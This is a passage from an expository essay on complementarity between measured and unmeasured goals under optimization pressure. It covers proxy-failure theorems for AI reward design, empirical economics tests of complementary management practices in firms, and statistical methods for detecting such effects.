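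Neth proposes two conditions that depend less on scale. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every reachable state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By the first theorem, the system then ends at a state that is not best for people. The condition depends only on which states are best, so transforming U without changing those states does not affect it. Compactness does not imply Minimal Balance. For example, compactness holds if the resources allow 2^(a + 3) + 2^m ≤ 20 and people value 2m + a. But raising a takes so many resources that people's best state is (m, a) = (3.58, 0), which is also where a system rewarded only for m ends.

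*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, that attribute ends at its floor, so people finish worse off than they began. Any transformation that preserves the ranking of states preserves Actual Balance. The condition allows some sacrifices. In Neth's illustration, a university department that maximizes its number of publications might do well to accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers makes up for publishing only insignificant ones.

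In the example with U = m + a, the best state with a = 0 is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that its balance may exist for a reason. That is plausible for many institutions but less so for badly run ones, where even a crude measure can do more good than harm by putting idle resources to use.

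### Complementary values make proxy failure worse

Neth does not ask how the outcome depends on whether people value the attributes as complements, but his example can be extended to find out. If his resources and proxy stay the same and people's value is m·a, every state without a is worth 0, including the one where the system ends up, while the best state is worth 11.0. Actual Balance holds from every starting state in which both attributes are positive. Even a system that starts at (0.1, 0.1), with most of its resources idle, leaves these people worse off.

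Intermediate cases come from U = m + a + c·m·a, where c is the strength of the complementarity.

| c | Best reachable state | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) | End state (4.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.23 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 6.64 | 6 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 12.16 | 10.5 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 17.68 | 15 | 8 | 4.25 |

The system does the same thing in every row. When people see the attributes as strong substitutes (c = −0.23), it reaches the best state for them. When c is 0, people lose if they start at (3, 3) and gain if they start at (2, 2). When c is above about 0.06, they lose from either starting point.

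The same holds for any two attributes with floors at zero. Define the surplus of a state as

g(m, a) = U(m, a) + U(0, 0) − U(m, 0) − U(0, a),

which is the diagonal comparison from the tutor's table. If U is supermodular, g is never negative. Now compare two groups of people who agree about every state in which one attribute is zero. One group's values are additively separable, and the other group's values are supermodular with surplus g. They agree about the end state, because a is zero there. They disagree about the start, which the second group values more highly by g. The second group's loss is therefore larger by exactly the surplus at the starting state. With c = 1, the surplus at (3, 3) is 9, and the loss grows from 1.75 to 10.75.

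Complementarity also makes the loss of a more harmful as the system raises m. An extra unit of a is worth 1 + c·m to people, so its value rises while the system is giving a up. If pressure raised both attributes instead, as in the bottom row of the table at the start of this section, the same interaction would add to people's gains.

According to Neth, people should pay to measure what they really value if doing so costs less than the gap between the best state and the end state. The gap is 2.4 when c is 0 and 13.4 when c is 1, so people who value the attributes as complements should be willing to pay much more to measure a.

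We need a fixed scale for U to make these comparisons of size, but not to tell whether people end up worse off. To test whether Actual Balance holds, one would have to ask people whether any reachable amount of m makes up for losing a altogether. They can answer by ranking states, without saying whether the attributes are complements.

### When the reward includes every attribute

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if the designers measure a and add it to the reward, the system can still fail people by trading the attributes off at the wrong rate. The paper studies "tradeoff proxies", which are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute people value, but may weigh the attributes differently than people do.

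In Neth's example, the reward is W·m + a. Equal weights (W = 1) match the values of people who care about m + a and also lead to the best state for people who care about m·a.

| W | m | a | m + a | m·a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 11.04 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 10.23 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 | 7.05 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 3.61 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

A reward that overweights *m* by a factor of two does little harm. At a factor of five, people who value the attributes additively lose 13 percent of the best possible value, and people who value them as complements lose 36 percent. At a factor of 19 or more, the system gives up *a* entirely, even though *a* still earns a reward.

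The general result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues assume that the set of reachable attribute values is bounded. They prove that, as optimizing power grows without limit, some tradeoff proxy leads people to a value of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. The "only if" part follows because any function that rises with every attribute reaches its maximum on the frontier. For the "if" part, they take any frontier state and construct a surface that touches the reachable set only there, and on which no point is above another. That surface is a level surface of some strictly increasing function, whose unique maximum on the reachable set is the chosen state.

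Their own example is an AI system that runs a restaurant's purchasing and cooking. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its reward increases with both. Better ingredients make customers happier but reduce the number of meals. Every state on the frontier is the best state for some such reward, including the one with as many meals as possible and no customer satisfaction.

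The possible extent of this kind of failure depends on the shape of the reachable set. If the set is a closed and bounded sublattice, every tradeoff proxy leads to the set's highest point, whatever its weights. When the attributes compete for resources, the frontier is a curve and the weights determine where on it the system ends. A proxy that includes every attribute still guarantees that the system ends on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that a system can reach the worst state in the set only if the set contains a state that is neither above nor below any other. They consider such sets possible but not very natural. The reachable set in Neth's example has no such state, since (0, 0) is below everything else.

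Cross and colleagues show that harmful proxies exist, but note that this doesn't make them likely. In another of their models, there is always a proxy that agrees with people's values almost everywhere but leads to the worst state. They build it by adding a very thin spike of reward at that state, and they concede that the construction isn't natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a harmful proxy is would require knowing how often training produces each kind. In the table above, too, only a large error in the weights does great harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assign probabilities to values and proxies, but their main theorem assumes that what people value is independent of what the system can reach, which rules out the protective link between m and a.

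### How people's values can reach the optimizer

Complementarity in U can affect what the optimizer does if someone builds it into the optimizer's payoff or limits. Subscriptions did this for the website, but with staff hours fixed, accuracy still fell when advertising rates rose.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to prevent the system from changing any omitted attribute. The designers can then reward m according to what it is worth to people at the current level of a, so any increase in the reward is also an increase in U. In Neth's example, starting from (3, 3) with a held at 3, the system can raise m to 3.58, which raises m·a from 9 to 10.75. Because m and a no longer compete for resources, it now helps that people value them as complements. But someone has to hold constant a large number of attributes that nobody measures, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell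 themselves call a difficult problem.

The other remedy is to change the reward as the state changes. At each step, the designers reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that give people the most value per unit of resources. Small steps then make people better off, as long as the system cuts omitted attributes only to free resources for rewarded ones. Without that condition, the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute a for a tiny gain in a rewarded attribute m, and the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

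Suppose people value m·a and the system starts at (m, a) = (2, 4), where the value is 8. Sensitivity is eight times higher for m than for a, so the designers reward m. The value rises to 11.04 when both attributes reach 3.32. Beyond that point, a has the higher sensitivity, so the reward should switch to a. If the designers keep rewarding m, the value falls back to 8 at (4, 2) and to 0 at (4.25, 0).

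Neth objects that this remedy assumes knowledge the designers lack. To compare sensitivities, they have to measure every attribute and know how U responds to it, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding rule, which is to stop optimizing when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether U is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to tell, because the effects of optimization can take time to appear and other events can also change U.

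A delay in noticing the decline does more harm when people value the attributes as complements. If the system has reached (4, 2) before anyone notices, gaining the remaining quarter of a unit of m would cut m + a from 6 to 4.25, a loss of under a third, but would cut m·a from 8 to 0.

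## How have economists tested for complementarity in firms?

The examples so far began with a known payoff function, which economists who study real firms don't have. They can see which practices a firm uses, and sometimes how productive it is, and must infer from this whether one practice raises the gain from another.

### A model of the modern factory

In 1990, Milgrom and Roberts tried to explain why American manufacturers were moving away from mass production. In their model, a firm chooses its price, how often to improve its products, how often to switch its machines between products, how fast to deliver orders and how many defects to tolerate. Lowering the price, improving products more often, switching machines more often, delivering faster or reducing defects each raises the gain from doing the others or leaves it unchanged. A firm that improves its products often must reset its machines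 often, so it gains more from machines that are cheap to reset. Cheap resetting lets it work in small batches, so it can deliver quickly without large stocks. Quick delivery attracts customers, and the more customers the firm has, the more it gains from cutting the cost of each unit.

Computers made design, machine control and order handling cheaper. In the model, these falling costs move all the choices in the same direction, including choices whose own costs have not changed. A small version shows how. Suppose a firm makes x product improvements a year and invests y in flexible machinery, with profit

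F = 10x − x²/2 − d·x − (4 − y)·x − y²,

where d is the cost of designing each improvement and 4 − y is the cost of resetting the machines for it. The cross-partial is 1. For d between 2 and 6, the best choices are x = 12 − 2d and y = 6 − d. When d falls from 4 to 3, the firm raises its improvements from 4 to 6 and its machinery from 2 to 3, although machinery costs the same as before. A firm that kept its machinery at 2 would make only 5 improvements.

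If real firms resemble this one, they should tend to adopt the new practices together, and a firm that adopts only some of them should gain little.

### Piece rates at Lincoln Electric

In 1995, Milgrom and Roberts applied the same theory to Lincoln Electric, a Cleveland maker of arc-welding equipment that paid most of its factory workers by the piece. Piece rates put pressure on a measured goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* that if a firm can easily measure volume but not quality, piece rates may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

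Lincoln also paid an annual bonus for what the piece rates missed. The bonus depended on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation, and in good years it nearly doubled workers' pay. Workers had to repair their own defective work in unpaid time. The company promised not to lay off long-serving workers, so they had less reason to fear that working faster would put someone out of a job. It also kept large stocks of half-finished goods so that each worker could go at his or her own pace, whereas the modern factory keeps these stocks small.

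To see why piece rates and merit bonuses might be complements, suppose piece rates alone add 5 to the company's payoff through higher output but lose 4 through neglected quality, for a net gain of 1. A merit bonus costs 1 to run and, among workers on hourly pay, improves quality by only 1, so alone it adds 0. Used with piece rates, the bonus prevents 3 of the 4 units of neglect, so the two together add 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The diagonal comparison (both plus neither, minus each alone) gives 3 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 2, which is positive, so the two rewards are complements in this example.

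Volume and quality are substitutes for the worker. If workers who produced more had also produced better, piece rates would have improved quality on their own, and the quality bonus would have had less damage to prevent. So a company's use of rewards for both volume and quality does not show that the two goals are complements for its workers, and it may be a sign that they are substitutes. The same caution applies to the finding by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999) that large drug companies combine strong incentives for applied research with promotions that depend on scientific publications.

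Lincoln could not repeat the success of its original plant at the plants it later bought or built elsewhere. The new plants may have lacked some part of the system, but economists can't identify which part from one company's history. They need to study many firms to do that.

### Two kinds of test

Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, sort the empirical work into studies of which practices firms adopt together and studies of how firms perform with different sets of practices.

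In an adoption study, economists check whether firms tend to adopt certain practices together. Suppose that half of 100 firms use teams and half use incentive pay. If the two choices were unrelated, about 25 firms would use both. If 40 use both, 40 use neither and 20 use only one, the practices may be complements. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1997) found that, among 273 large American firms, heavy users of information technology also tended to decentralize decisions and rely more on skilled workers. The test assumes that managers know which practices are profitable, since it infers profitability from their choices.

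A performance study compares the results of firms that use neither practice, one of them, or both. Economists usually estimate

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB,

where y is performance and A and B are 1 for firms that use the practice and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β₃ is the surplus from the two-by-two table, and a positive value means that joint adoption pays more than the sum of its parts.

The sign of β₃ can depend on how y is scaled, as it did for readers' value. If output per worker is 100 with neither practice, 120 with A, 130 with B and 156 with both, then β₃ is 6, but it is 0 if the economist uses the logarithm of output, as many do. A firm earns money from units of output, so the first figure is more relevant to its decision.

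For K practices, supermodularity requires one inequality for each pair of practices at each setting of the others, or 2^(K−2) × K(K − 1)/2 in total. That is 6 for three practices and 24 for four. In *Complementarities in Innovation Policy* (2005), Pierre Mohnen and Lars-Hendrik Röller estimated a separate payoff for every combination and then tested the inequalities together. They studied obstacles to innovation reported by firms in four European countries. Removing several obstacles at once mattered for whether a firm innovated at all, but the obstacles looked more like substitutes in their effect on how much an innovating firm innovated.

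Such a test can be inconclusive. If the estimated surplus is 1 and its standard error is 2, the data fit a true surplus of 3 about as well as one of −1, so a researcher can reject neither complementarity nor substitutability. Failing to reject complementarity in a small sample is therefore only weak support for it.

### When good management looks like complementarity

The firms that adopt a practice are usually those that expect to gain from it. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows how this can make both kinds of test misleading.

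Suppose well-run firms gain 2 from each of two practices, and other firms lose 1 from each. Payoffs are additive for every firm:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firm | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other firm | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If every well-run firm adopts both practices and every other firm adopts neither, adoption is perfectly correlated even when neither practice affects the gain from the other. In that case, an adoption study would wrongly indicate strong complementarity, and a performance study could not estimate β₃ because no firm uses only one practice.

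If the sample also includes firms that gain 1 from A and lose 1 from B, and others that gain 1 from B and lose 1 from A, each of these firms adopts only the practice it gains from. The researcher then sees an average gain of 0 for firms with neither practice, 1 for firms with A, 1 for firms with B and 4 for firms with both, and estimates a surplus of 4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2. This estimate is wrong for every firm in the sample, because the firms that adopt both practices are those that gain most from each.

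The error can also go the other way, making additive practices look like strong substitutes. Suppose specialists gain 3 from one practice and lose from the other, while all-rounders gain 1 from each. The estimated surplus is then 2 + 0 − 3 − 3 = −4, although the true surplus is 0. Athey and Stern find that the sign of the bias depends on how the unobserved gains from the practices are correlated and on whether the practices are complements.

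Following the same firms over time helps only partly. It removes differences in how productive the firms were at the start, but a well-run firm that adopts both practices will still improve by 4, and a specialist that adopts one will improve by 1.

Athey and Stern's remedy is to find something that changes the cost of a practice and is unrelated to the firms' unobserved gains. Suppose a regional government pays firms 1.5 to adopt A. The other firms in the table above would then gain 0.5 from A and still lose 1 from B, so they would adopt only A. The share of firms using B would not change, as we expect when payoffs are additive. If using both practices added a surplus of 1.5, these firms would have earned −0.5 from both before the subsidy and adopted neither. After it, they would earn 1 from both and only 0.5 from A alone, so they would adopt B as well.

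Topkis's theorem can be used to test whether two practices, A and B, are complements by checking whether firms that receive a subsidy for A also do more of B. The test can mislead if the subsidy also leads firms to change a third practice that interferes with B, as homework interfered with curiosity.

### What the studies of firms found

The best-known performance study, *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997), compared 36 steel production lines owned by 17 companies. All the lines did the same kind of finishing work, so the researchers could measure productivity the same way on each, as the share of scheduled time that the line was running. They collected the data by visiting steel plants. Ichniowski (1995) describes a sample of up to 2,190 monthly observations, a little over five years for the average line, along with interviews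 with managers and details of the machinery.

Some production lines had narrow job definitions, strict work rules and hourly pay with close supervision. Others combined incentive pay, teams, flexible job assignments, employment security and training. Ichniowski and colleagues found that lines with the full set of newer practices were substantially more productive, but that adopting a single practice alone had no effect. In a follow-up with 41 American and Japanese lines, Ichniowski and Shaw (1999) reported that most American plants had one or two features of the Japanese system and only a minority had nearly all of it. They again found that the whole system raised productivity.

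Comparing such similar lines rules out many other explanations, such as differences in product or technology. The data cover several years, so the researchers could also compare a line before and after it changed its practices. They could not rule out that the lines with the most to gain from the full system were the ones that switched to it.

The study also tests something weaker than supermodularity. The five practices listed above alone give 32 possible combinations and 80 inequalities, far too many to test with 36 lines, so Ichniowski and colleagues compared whole systems. A system can earn more than the sum of its parts without every pair of practices being complements, as an example from Porter and Siggelkow shows. A firm can adopt any of three practices, and it earns 0 with none, 1 with any one, 3 with any two and 4 with all three. All three together earn more than the sum of what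 each earns alone. But A and B are substitutes once the firm has practice C, because adding A then gains 2 without B and only 1 with it.

Helper (1997), in *Complementarity and Cost Reduction*, surveyed 171 plants that made car parts in the United States and Canada and followed their costs from 1988 to 1992. In plants with employee involvement programs, which ask production workers to help improve the process, costs fell more when the plant also had certain supporting programs. Plants without employee involvement got no benefit from the supporting programs, and their costs fell mainly when their volume grew. We would expect this pattern if the programs are complements. But the two groups cut their costs by the same amount. Plants with none of the programs had another way to reach the same result, so the finding gives no reason to think that every plant should have adopted them.

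Novak and Stern (2009), in *Complementarity Among Vertical Integration Decisions*, studied adoption by looking at whether carmakers developed each system in a new model, such as the brakes, themselves or bought it from a supplier. They found that a carmaker was more likely to develop a system itself when it was also developing more of the others. Athey and Stern's objection applies here, since some companies may simply be good at developing everything. To separate that explanation from complementarity, Novak and Stern used conditions that affected the choice for one system but not for the rest. They also found that the link was strongest where systems depended closely on one another and where coordination was hard to monitor, a pattern that general skill at in-house development would not obviously produce.

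Some studies have found little or no evidence of complementarity. Athey and Stern later studied emergency call centers and found no evidence that better information technology and call-taker training were complements. Black and Lynch (2001) used a broad sample of American manufacturers and found no interactions among workplace practices, except between unions and profit sharing for non-managers. In *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman (2010) found no evidence that computers and organizational redesign were complements in a large sample of workplaces followed over time.

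Cappelli and Neumark (2001) found few complementarities in American census data. One was between job rotation and self-managed teams, but each practice lowered labor productivity by itself, and their combined effect was close to zero. A firm would have had no reason to adopt either or both. The tutor who should skip reading even though it complements drill is in the same situation.

Ennen and Richter's review of this literature, *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, recommends that researchers study many practices at once, because a few selected ones describe an organization poorly. This advice makes sense given the steel results, but it is hard to carry out because each added practice doubles the number of combinations.

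### How large an experiment has to be

An experiment avoids Athey and Stern's problem because the researcher, not the firm, decides who gets which practice. The simplest design, a two-by-two factorial experiment, has four equal groups: neither practice, A only, B only and both. It can measure the interaction between A and B, but much less precisely than it measures the effect of either one.

Suppose there are N firms, with N/4 in each group, and that results vary from firm to firm with variance σ². The average result in each group then has variance σ²/(N/4) = 4σ²/N. The main effect of A is its average gain with and without B:

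½(both − B only) + ½(A only − neither).

Each of the four group averages has a weight of plus or minus ½. The weights are squared in the variance, so the variance of the main effect is 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The interaction is

both − A only − B only + neither,

where each weight is plus or minus 1, so its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N. This is four times as large. Variance falls in proportion to the number of firms, so the researcher needs four times as many firms to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect.

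With 400 firms and σ = 10, the standard error is 1 for the main effect and 2 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1 takes 1,600 firms. Interactions are also often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. In the first version of the tutor's table, drill adds 3 without reading and 4 with it, so its main effect is 3.5 and the interaction is 1. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect would take 4 × 3.5² = 49 times the sample.

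Estimates are even less precise when firms chose their own practices. If 190 of the 400 firms use both practices, 190 use neither, 10 use only the first and 10 only the second, the standard error of the interaction is about 4.6 instead of 2, because it depends mostly on the two small groups. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, points out that clustering makes it hard to estimate the marginal impact of a practice. The clustering that adoption studies treat as evidence of complementarity therefore makes performance studies harder.

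Recent experiments have found both positive and negative interactions. In *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (2019), Isaac Mbiti, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues randomly assigned 350 Tanzanian schools to receive grants, bonuses for teachers based on test results, both or neither. After two years, grants alone had not raised test scores, but grants and bonuses together had raised them by significantly more than the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason is that teachers make better use of materials when they have a stronger incentive to raise scores. This result concerns only m, because grants and bonuses can be complements in raising scores whether the extra effort on scores helps or harms curiosity.

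In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Experts rated their solutions. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, the average rating was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 higher for individuals with AI and 0.39 higher for pairs with AI. Adding a teammate therefore raised the rating by 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it. The estimated interaction is the difference, −0.22, so a teammate and an AI assistant look like substitutes.

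The formula above gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.14 with 800 independent results in four equal groups, so an estimate of −0.22 would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The actual trial had fewer independent results, since each pair produced one solution, though adjusting for differences between participants can recover some precision. The data are good evidence that AI helped but weaker evidence that it made teammates less useful. AI models have also improved a great deal since the trial, so the interaction may have changed.

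### When the interaction depends on the rest of the firm

Even a precise estimate may not apply to other firms. Porter and Siggelkow argue that whether two practices are complements can depend on what else a firm does. For example, a clothing chain gains more from daily deliveries if its stores order every day than if they order once a week. These practices are therefore complements, but only if the chain has a checkout system that tracks what each store has sold, because ordering every day has no advantage without that information.

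One example is Vanguard, a mutual fund company owned by its fund shareholders, which took over both the distribution of its funds and the management of some of their investments. Each change cut costs, and Vanguard passed the savings on to its investors as higher returns. Investors move their money disproportionately toward funds with higher returns, so each saving was worth more when combined with the other. The effect was strongest for index and bond funds, where small differences in cost matter most. Other companies manage investments but leave distribution to someone else, or do the reverse, which suggests that the two activities are not complements for every company.

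Whether two practices are complements can also change over time within a firm. In the 1980s, the clothing company Liz Claiborne set fashion trends for professional women and could sell everything it made, so it needed only to ship its clothes by the start of the season. Faster design and faster communication with suppliers were substitutes, because once one had made production fast enough, the other added nothing. In the 1990s, customers became less loyal and department stores wanted to reorder during the season, so speed became valuable and the two improvements became complements. According to Porter and Siggelkow, the company's managers did not fully realize this, which contributed to its decline.

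A study that pools different firms can miss such differences. In the earlier example, a firm earns 0, 1, 3 or 4 with none, one, two or all three practices. The surplus from combining A and B is 3 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 1 when the firm lacks C, and 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −1 when it has C. If half the firms in a balanced sample have C, the estimated interaction between A and B is zero. The researcher would conclude that the two practices are unrelated, although they interact in every firm.

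A researcher can test whether C changes the interaction by estimating it separately for firms with and without C. Each half of the sample gives an estimate with variance 16σ²/(N/2), so the difference between the two has variance 64σ²/N, sixteen times that of a main effect. The researcher must also already suspect that C is the practice that matters.

Porter and Siggelkow report one reanalysis of this kind. MacDuffie (1995) had concluded from data on car assembly plants around the world that flexible production systems improved both productivity and quality. MacDuffie and Siggelkow (2002) reanalyzed the same data and found that only the work practices, such as formal teams, helped all plants alike. Human resource practices, such as ongoing training, helped more in plants that assembled newer models. The benefit of combining those practices with low inventories depended on how much the parts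 varied from car to car.

The choice of performance measure can also hide the effect of a firm's context. Many studies use labor productivity because it is easy to compare across plants. But a firm that makes customized products might lose sales by adopting practices that raise output per worker but make customization harder. The practices would then be complements in producing output but might be substitutes in profit, which determines what the firm chooses.

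The effect of pressure is hard to predict partly because pressure can change the context. With the same payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4 for zero, one, two and three practices, and costs of 1.1 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.5 for C, the firm's best choice is A and B, which gives a net payoff of 3 − 2.3 = 0.7. If a new reward for C lowers its net cost to 0.5, all three practices give 1.2, but A and C give 1.4, so the firm adopts C and drops B.

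A researcher who tested each pair of practices in firms without the third would find that all three pairs are complements and predict that a reward for C could not reduce B. If the three practices together were worth 6 instead of 4, the prediction would be right, and the firm would keep all three before and after the reward. The two cases differ only in the payoff from using all three practices at once, so no test that leaves out that combination can tell them apart.

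## How could the conditions be checked when one attribute is not measured?

The economists in the last section could observe whether a firm used teams or incentive pay. The unmeasured attribute, a, is harder to observe. An interviewer who spent an hour with every pupil could probably rate curiosity quite well, but no school district would pay for that each term. A check on complementarity therefore has to rely on a few measurements of a, or on none.

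### The premise and the conclusion

By Topkis's theorem, if F is supermodular on a lattice and pressure favors higher choices, then a does not fall as t rises. A researcher can test either the premise or the conclusion.

Testing the conclusion takes less data. The researcher raises t and checks whether a rises or falls. If a falls, and the optimizer was not indifferent between the old and new values of a, some part of the premise is false. If a rises, the premise may still be false, as it is for the earlier payoff whose interaction changes sign at m = 1.5.

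To test the premise, the researcher needs to know the optimizer's payoff at many combinations of m and a, including some it would never choose. But if the premise holds over a whole range of m and a, the researcher knows the effect of every pressure that keeps the optimizer within that range.

If the researcher has estimates of those payoffs, the test in Fang and Seo (2019), *A Projection Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions That Form Convex Cones*, can be applied to supermodularity. It finds the supermodular function closest to the estimates and checks whether the distance between them is larger than chance would produce. In the version of the tutor's table where drill and reading are substitutes, the payoffs are 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the diagonal comparison gives −1. The closest supermodular table is 0.25, 1.75, 2.75 and 4.25, which moves each entry by a quarter. Whether changes of that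 size are evidence against supermodularity depends on how noisy the estimates are.

For a two-by-two table, this is the usual test of an interaction, but with more levels it checks every rectangle at once. It works because a sum of supermodular functions is supermodular. A sum of quasi-supermodular functions need not be quasi-supermodular (the tutor's table stopped being so when the effort cost was added), so the test does not carry over directly to the version that uses only rankings.

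Researchers often observe choices but not payoffs. *Profit maximization and supermodular technology* (2009) covers the case where the data include a firm's inputs and their prices but not its output or profit. The paper gives a condition, cyclic supermodularity, that the data satisfy if and only if a supermodular technology could have generated them. Dziewulski and Quah, in *Testing for production with complementarities*, develop a similar test for finite data sets.

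For two observations, we can derive a necessary condition in a few lines. Let r be the pair of rewards (t, b), where b is the reward per unit of a. The optimizer chooses x at rewards r and x′ at rewards r′. At r, x is at least as good as the join x ∨ x′, and at r′, x′ is at least as good as the meet x ∧ x′. If −C is supermodular, adding the two inequalities gives

(r′ − r)·(x ∨ x′ − x) ≥ 0.

The second bracket holds the increases in the goals that went up, so those goals must, on balance, have become more rewarding. Exchanging the labels shows that the goals that went down cannot, on balance, have become more rewarding. If a district raises its rewards for scores and for curiosity together and curiosity falls, the payoff cannot be supermodular. This happens in the running example with k = 0.5, where raising t from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 1.1 lowers a from 0.67 to 0.13.

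All these tests need some measurements of a, but a researcher can check the lattice half of the premise without them by asking whether the optimizer could combine the high m of one plan with the high a of another. It can't if each requires the same ten staff hours.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct test of the conclusion is an experiment. A district randomly assigns schools or pupils to a low or high value of t, and interviewers then carefully measure attribute a for a random sample at each level.

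The sample can be small compared with the population. Suppose a falls by 0.67, as in the running example, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 2. With n interviews at each level of pressure, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2√(2/n). Making the fall three standard errors wide takes 162 interviews at each level, whether the district has ten thousand pupils or a million. (This assumes that the district assigns pupils one by one. Assigning whole schools takes more, for a reason that comes up again below.)

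Predictions can reduce the number of interviews needed. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, describe prediction-powered inference, which starts from a rule that predicts the outcome for everyone, perhaps from attendance and library records. The researcher averages the predictions, uses the audited cases to estimate their average error, and corrects for it. If predictions cost almost nothing and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, about 41 interviews at each level can replace 162.

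The correction at each level of pressure t has to be estimated from cases at that level. Suppose the average predicted curiosity rises from 1 to 1.5 when t goes up. Interviews show that the predictions are right on average at low t but 0.9 too high at high t, perhaps because pupils now borrow library books to collect points. The corrected averages are 1 and 0.6, so curiosity fell by 0.4. Using the low-t correction of zero at both levels would instead give a rise of 0.5.

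This test does not require the optimizer to maximize anything. It does assume that the interviews capture a and that the trial lasts long enough for the school to adjust everything else, such as its homework policy.

### Inferring the answer from the measured goal alone

Some attributes are hard to measure even at great expense. The following test uses only m. Let V(t, b) be the best payoff that the optimizer can reach when each unit of m earns t and each unit of a earns b:

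V(t, b) = max [t·m + b·a − C(m, a)].

If t rises by a tiny amount, V rises by that amount times m. The optimizer will also adjust its choices, but near a best choice small adjustments add almost nothing to the payoff. So the slope of V in t is m and, for the same reason, the slope of V in b is a. The order in which we differentiate V makes no difference, which gives

∂a/∂t = ∂²V/∂t∂b = ∂m/∂b.

The response of a to its rival's reward equals the response of m to the reward for a. In the running example,

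V = (t² + b² − 2k·t·b)/(2(1 − k²)),

and both responses are −k/(1 − k²). At k = 0.5 each is −0.67, and at k = −0.5 each is 0.67. To learn what pressure on m would do to a, we can therefore make a a little easier or more rewarding and watch m. If m falls, pressure on m will lower a.

Economists call equalities of this kind Hotelling conditions, after Harold Hotelling's 1932 work. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, illustrated them with a firm that buys caviar and fertilizer. If a higher price of fertilizer always makes the firm buy more caviar, he could predict that a higher price of caviar would make it buy more fertilizer, an experiment he had "never seen performed". Samuelson was writing about inputs that an observer could count. He did not propose applying the equality to an unmeasured attribute, though that test can be derived from his result.

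The tutors who split ten hours between drill and reading are an example of this check. At t = 2, the tutor who pays 9 for books per hour of reading spends 2.25 hours on reading, and the score is 25.19. If the books cost 8 instead, reading rises to 2.5 hours and the score to 26.25. An observer who sees only the score can infer from this rise that a larger bonus would increase reading. The tutor who enjoys reading spends 6.75 hours on it, and the score is also 25.19. If reading becomes more enjoyable by 1, this tutor spends 7 hours on it and the score falls to 24, so a larger bonus would reduce reading. Because the initial scores are equal, the observer can distinguish the tutors only by how the scores change when reading becomes cheaper or more enjoyable.

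Samuelson assumed a smooth, strongly concave revenue function, but a version of the equality holds without either property. Let t rise to t′ and b rise to b′, and consider

V(t′, b′) − V(t′, b) − V(t, b′) + V(t, b).

This equals the rise in a that t′ causes, added up over all rewards between b and b′. It also equals the rise in m that b′ causes, added up over all pressures between t and t′. The website that hires a fact-checker when t passes 1.75 provides a check. Suppose t rises from 1.7 to 1.8 and a subsidy of up to 0.05 covers part of the fact-checker's cost. For subsidies below 0.025, the rise in t makes the site hire, which raises a by 1, so the total for a is 1 × 0.025 = 0.025. For t between 1.7 and 1.75, the full subsidy makes the site hire, which raises m by 0.5, so the total for m is 0.5 × 0.05, also 0.025.

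The equality also reflects limited resources. Suppose the website with ten staff hours has the payoff t·m + b·a + m·a. Its best choices are m = (10 + t − b)/2 and a = (10 − t + b)/2, so each goal falls by 1/2 when the other's reward rises by 1, even though the two are complements in the payoff. The reciprocity test therefore tests the conclusion, and cannot show whether a fall comes from the payoff or from the budget.

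The test depends on a few conditions.

The change that raises the return on a must not also raise the return on m. Suppose each unit of the new reward for a also adds 0.6 to the return on m, perhaps because books come with free practice questions. At k = 0.5, m then responds by (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75 = 0.13 instead of −0.67, so the goals look like complements even though they are substitutes.

We must know that the change makes the unmeasured goal, a, more attractive. The strength of the change does not affect the sign of the response in the measured goal, m. But if m does not move, either the goals are independent or the change was too weak to matter, and we can't tell which from m alone.

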